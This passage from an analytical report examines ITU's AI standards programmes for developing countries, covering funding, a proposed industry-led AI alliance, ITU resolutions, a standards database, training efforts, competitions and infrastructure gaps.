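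A related problem is that some of the funding for participation comes from countries with large technology exporters. Japan's communications ministry supports BSG and pays for a project on AI standards in Asia and the Pacific, including a workshop in Kuala Lumpur described in ITU's *Highlights* (2025). China's government offered partial fellowships for a women's network event at a regional meeting in August 2024, according to an ITU circular. A delegate can accept a plane ticket and still oppose the donor's proposals, but money from ITU's regular budget would leave less doubt about the delegate's independence. BSG has its own line in that budget, although Resolution 44 makes much of the work subject to "available resources".

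### An AI alliance outside ITU

In autumn 2026, the European standards body ETSI signed a letter of intent with Korea's TTA and Japan's TTC to explore a global partnership for AI specifications. The partnership would be led by industry and modeled on 3GPP, the group behind LTE, according to Telecompaper's *ETSI to explore 3GPP-inspired AI standards partnership with Japanese, South Korean peers*. All three bodies are already partners in 3GPP, and Ellsberger, ETSI's director general, says ETSI's partnership with TTC dates to 1999.

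Onoe can hardly object to the model, since LTE is his best example of a standard that spread. An alliance of companies that intend to build the products may also agree faster than a body of 194 states. If AI developed as mobile phones did, countries outside the alliance could eventually buy cheaper products that work together.

But developing countries would have less say in the design. 3GPP's partners are standards bodies from Europe, the United States, China, India, Japan and South Korea, and companies take part by joining one of them. A Kenyan software company could apply to join ETSI, but a Kenyan regulator with no such company to rely on would have few ways to take part. BSG's fellowships wouldn't help, because they pay for ITU-T meetings. If the alliance later brought finished specifications to ITU for approval, developing countries would again be involved only at the last stage.

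The letter covers only preliminary activities, so none of this is settled. The founders could still invite regional bodies from Africa and Latin America to join as partners. This would be much easier before the first specification than after it.

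## ITU's AI programmes for developing countries

In *Help us ensure that AI standards create a better world*, Onoe (2024) wrote that AI must be governed in everyone's interest and that "standards and capacity building must help make this happen". Capacity building is the UN's term for training people and strengthening institutions. ITU now offers AI courses, competitions, a lab and a catalogue of AI standards. Much of this runs through AI for Good, a platform ITU started with other UN agencies in 2017 to find practical uses for AI.

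### What members asked for

The New Delhi assembly, which closed ten days after Onoe's post, adopted ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024) on AI. Members gave Onoe alone the task of spreading information about ITU-T's work on AI, particularly for developing countries. Together with ITU's secretary-general and the directors of its radio and development bureaus, he must also support AI for Good, look for opportunities to cooperate on standards, and give technical guidance on implementing AI standards, again with developing countries in mind.

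Members asked less of themselves. They "invited" one another to promote ITU-T's AI Recommendations, share their experience and advise on training.

The guidance on implementation suits Onoe, who cares more about the use of standards than about their number. But the resolution contains no targets, deadlines or budget, so he could carry out every instruction even if no country adopted a standard. It also covers only AI that supports telecommunications and information technology, such as software that predicts when a phone mast will fail. A tool for screening CVs probably wouldn't qualify.

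ITU's development sector is also responsible for training. A resolution that Egypt proposed requires the sector to provide technical assistance and capacity building with a focus on developing countries, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*. Onoe therefore deserves only part of the credit or blame for several of the programmes he promotes.

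ITU's broader mandate on AI is Resolution 214, which member states adopted in 2022. There were six proposals to change it at the Doha conference in November 2026. Five were modest, according to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. The sixth came from the United States, which had helped to propose the original text. The US proposal would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and prohibited ITU from supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics. This would have conflicted with Onoe's argument that standards help regulators, and with ITU's courses on AI governance.

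ITU has published only a summary of what the states agreed. Of the 179 states that attended, 158 signed the final texts, but ITU restricts access to those texts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists international AI standards and helping developing countries build AI skills among the priorities, so this part of the mandate seems to have survived. AI governance and ethics are not on the list. The United States may have got some of what it wanted, or the summary may just be short. The list also has no separate item on the standardization gap, and the assembly that governs BSG isn't due to meet again until 2028.

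### A catalogue of AI standards

Onoe's deputy, Bilel Jamoussi, launched the AI Standards Exchange Database in July 2025 with more than 700 standards and technical reports. It had more than 800 by March 2026, according to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). Its contributors are ITU, ISO, IEC, the IEEE, the Internet Engineering Task Force, ETSI and TTA. ETSI and TTA are also exploring the AI alliance outside ITU, so the database may at least help other countries see what such an alliance produces.

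A health ministry that wants to buy software for reading X-rays can search the database for AI in health and narrow the results by type of standard or by publisher. In Jamoussi's demonstration, which Digital Watch transcribed, such a search returned three IEEE standards. The database also tracks standards still under development. This may be its most valuable feature for a small country, which needs to know about a draft before it can object to it.

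Jamoussi said users could click on a standard "and have access to it", but he didn't say that the full text would be free. The ministry will probably find only a title and a price for many ISO and IEC entries.

The ministry will also have to work out which standards it needs. At the launch, Amandeep Gill, the UN technology envoy, said the proliferation of standards often confuses governments and industries, and that some standards may overlap or be unfit for their purpose. A search tool makes the overlap easier to see, but someone at the ministry still has to judge whether a standard suits the country's hospitals. Jamoussi promised training to go with the database in 2026. ITU counts the entries in the database, but it would learn more by counting the ministries that have put a standard they found there into a contract.

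### Ten thousand trainees

ITU launched the AI Skills Coalition in September 2024 to give people access to AI courses. Onoe said it should help everyone from regulators to the next generation of innovators "keep pace", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Bridging the AI innovation gap* (2025). The Coalition aimed to train 10,000 people in 2025, with an emphasis on developing countries, as ITU (2025) told a UN commission that November.

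It is unclear whether the programme succeeded. When ITU described the Coalition to its governing Council in March 2026, it didn't say how many people the programme had trained. That omission is hard to excuse because ITU gave numbers for smaller efforts in the same report, such as the 650 members of its community for AI experts aged 18 to 30.

A total would need explanation anyway, because an official who spends a week drafting a national AI plan and a student who finishes a short online lesson would each count as one person trained. ITU's separate course on AI governance is one of the more demanding kinds of training. It began in Geneva in October 2025 with participants from 33 countries, and ITU then took it to Asia, Africa and the Americas. Participants work together on five-year roadmaps for governing AI that their governments could use.

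The Coalition's next plans have less to do with standards. With Google's charitable arm and the foundation of the musician will.i.am, ITU will train high-school teachers and set up AI clubs in Ghana, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire. The clubs are for pupils aged 10 to 18, especially girls and children in rural or poorly served areas. They may be a good idea, but it will be a long time before pupils who learn robotics this year can help negotiate standards.

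### The Asia-Pacific training of 2025

One project, the Japanese-funded one in Asia and the Pacific, deals with AI standards directly. ITU's standards and development sectors run it together. ITU's *Next generation regulations in the digital era*, a set of slides from September 2025, gives the programme for its first year:

| Dates in 2025 | Place | For whom | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 May | Delhi | India, Nepal, Bhutan, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka, Maldives | 74 |
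| 9–11 September | Kuala Lumpur | Malaysia, Thailand, Laos, Cambodia, Mongolia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brunei, Timor-Leste | About 80 registered |
| 22–26 September | Bhutan | Bhutanese civil servants | No separate figure |
| 8–10 October | Cambodia | Cambodia | No separate figure |

ITU later reported a total of 253 people from 16 member states. If everyone who registered in Kuala Lumpur attended, the two national workshops together trained about 100 people (253 − 74 − 80 = 99).

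National workshops have an advantage over regional ones because they can train the regulator, the ministry and the people who run the tests together. These groups all have to agree on a standard before it can go into a country's rules, and a lone official returning from Delhi would have to persuade them. But the Bhutan session taught "AI Fundamentals", so some of the 253 trainees may not have learned much about standards.

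The project also included a study of the region's least developed, landlocked and small island countries. Government readiness for AI in these countries was less than half the global average, and the main barriers were poor Internet connections and a shortage of skilled people. Fiji, Bangladesh and Mongolia had the highest rates of AI adoption among them. None of the 15 countries that ITU listed for the regional workshops is a Pacific island state, even though distance makes it especially hard for such states to send people to Geneva.

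ITU hasn't reported what the trainees did after the training. It could write to all 253 a year later and ask whether they had used an AI standard in a rule, a call for bids or a test. Those who hadn't used one would be less likely to answer, but even 20 concrete examples would be better evidence than the attendance figures.

ITU's multimedia study group has produced more than 150 AI-related Recommendations, a large share of the roughly 470 AI standards and related publications that ITU has issued or is developing. But there is no regional group for multimedia, so a trainee who wanted to change a standard, such as a Cambodian engineer with an idea about image coding, would have to take the proposal straight to the full study group.

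### Competitions and the new lab

ITU has run AI competitions since 2020. Entrants build and test AI models for practical problems, such as managing a phone network or interpreting maps and satellite data. Onoe said in May 2024 that "most of our competitors are students from developing countries", according to Digital Watch. A year later he said most participants were students from Africa, and added, "I find that powerful." He gave no numbers either time.

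These competitions fit Onoe's idea of a useful standard better than a course does, because some require entrants to apply ITU standards. A student who builds a working model around a standard soon finds out where its text is vague. ITU says the competitions also contribute to its standards work, but it doesn't identify a standard that changed because of a student's entry.

A winning student from a country with little technology industry may have to emigrate to use what the competition taught. A newer contest, which ITU runs with the IEEE's humanitarian branch, tries to avoid this by starting from needs in the Gambia, Lesotho and Bangladesh. Entrants use open-source generative AI for health, farming and climate problems, and the organisers want governments to deploy the results. Continued use of these tools, for example in a Lesotho clinic two years from now, would be a stronger result than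 a large number of entrants.

The AI for Good Lab is the newest programme. In *AI for Good 2026*, Onoe (2026) wrote that it helps developing countries "connect solutions, skills, standards and policy" but named no country, budget or result. The description fits the existing programmes almost as well. In 2025 ITU reviewed more than 100 of its AI activities to decide which to expand, keep or close, but it didn't tell the Council which ones it would close. It has since asked for more money. The lab could be worth having if it brought the scattered programmes together, but running it as one more separate programme would make it harder to find out which of them work.

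### Data centres, electricity and choice

In the same July 2026 article, Onoe described gaps in infrastructure and access that training can't close. Only 32 countries have data centres specialised for AI. Developing countries other than China have half of the world's Internet users but less than 10 per cent of its data-centre capacity. About 90 per cent of Africa's data is stored on other continents. An estimated 2.2 billion people don't use the Internet, many can't afford a smartphone, and unreliable electricity holds many countries back.

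These figures measure different kinds of exclusion. A nurse in Nairobi with a good connection can use an AI model that runs in Europe, so a country without data centres can still have access to AI. But it depends on foreign companies for prices and service, and on foreign laws to protect its data. Someone without a connection or electricity can't use the model at all.

Onoe's answer mainly addresses dependence. He argues that no country can build everything AI requires on its own, but that open standards let each one keep the freedom to decide "who to buy from, who to partner with, and on what terms".

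He doesn't explain the mechanism, but it probably works through the cost of switching suppliers. For example, a health ministry might store patient records with one AI supplier in that supplier's own format. If converting the records and rewriting the ministry's software would cost $3 million, the supplier can charge up to $3 million more than a rival before the ministry gains by leaving. If an open format cuts the switching cost to $1 million, the supplier can charge only up to $1 million more. The ministry benefits even if it never switches, because it can credibly threaten to leave.

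Switching is harder with AI, however, because two models that accept the same records may give different diagnoses, whereas two phones that follow the same standard will carry a call in much the same way. The ministry would have to test the new model on its own patients, and perhaps in its own languages, before trusting it. Shared test methods would reduce this work but not eliminate it.

Open standards also give countries more choice only where alternatives exist, and they don't provide a second data centre or a reliable power supply. They may make equipment cheaper through the competition and mass production that Onoe describes, but a cheaper server is of little use to a hospital with electricity for six hours a day. Onoe accepts much of this. He tells countries to keep investing in broadband, data centres and cloud services, and suggests that this may be the cheapest way for many of them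 to build AI capacity. His argument about bargaining power is persuasive for countries that are already connected, but the 2.2 billion people offline need the investment first.

One ITU programme, the AI for Good Sandbox, gives researchers and policymakers shared access to computers, datasets and models so that they can test ideas in line with ITU standards. ITU doesn't say how much computing power the Sandbox provides. A shared facility could let a university in a poor country run an experiment it couldn't otherwise afford, but it won't meet the computing needs of a national health service.

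### A chance to join early

Onoe's argument about choice may matter most for AI agents, because common rules for them are still unsettled. He says more than half of all Internet traffic is already automated. In July 2026 ITU launched a focus group to prepare identity and trust frameworks for agents. Focus groups do preparatory work for ITU's study groups and are open to non-members.

Almost every government is already an ITU member, so this openness mainly helps local companies, universities and consumer groups. They can take part without paying membership fees, although they still need an expert with time to spare.

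Their knowledge could change the design. For example, an agent might order seed for a farmer and pay through a mobile-money service. An identity scheme that looks secure might require the service to check the agent's credentials online before every payment. Where the network fails several times a day, payments would fail too. Letting the service verify a signed credential offline, within a spending limit, would work better there, though it would add some risk of fraud. An engineer who has run a payment service on an unreliable network would see the problem with online checks at once, and it is much cheaper to fix before banks and phone companies have built their systems around them.
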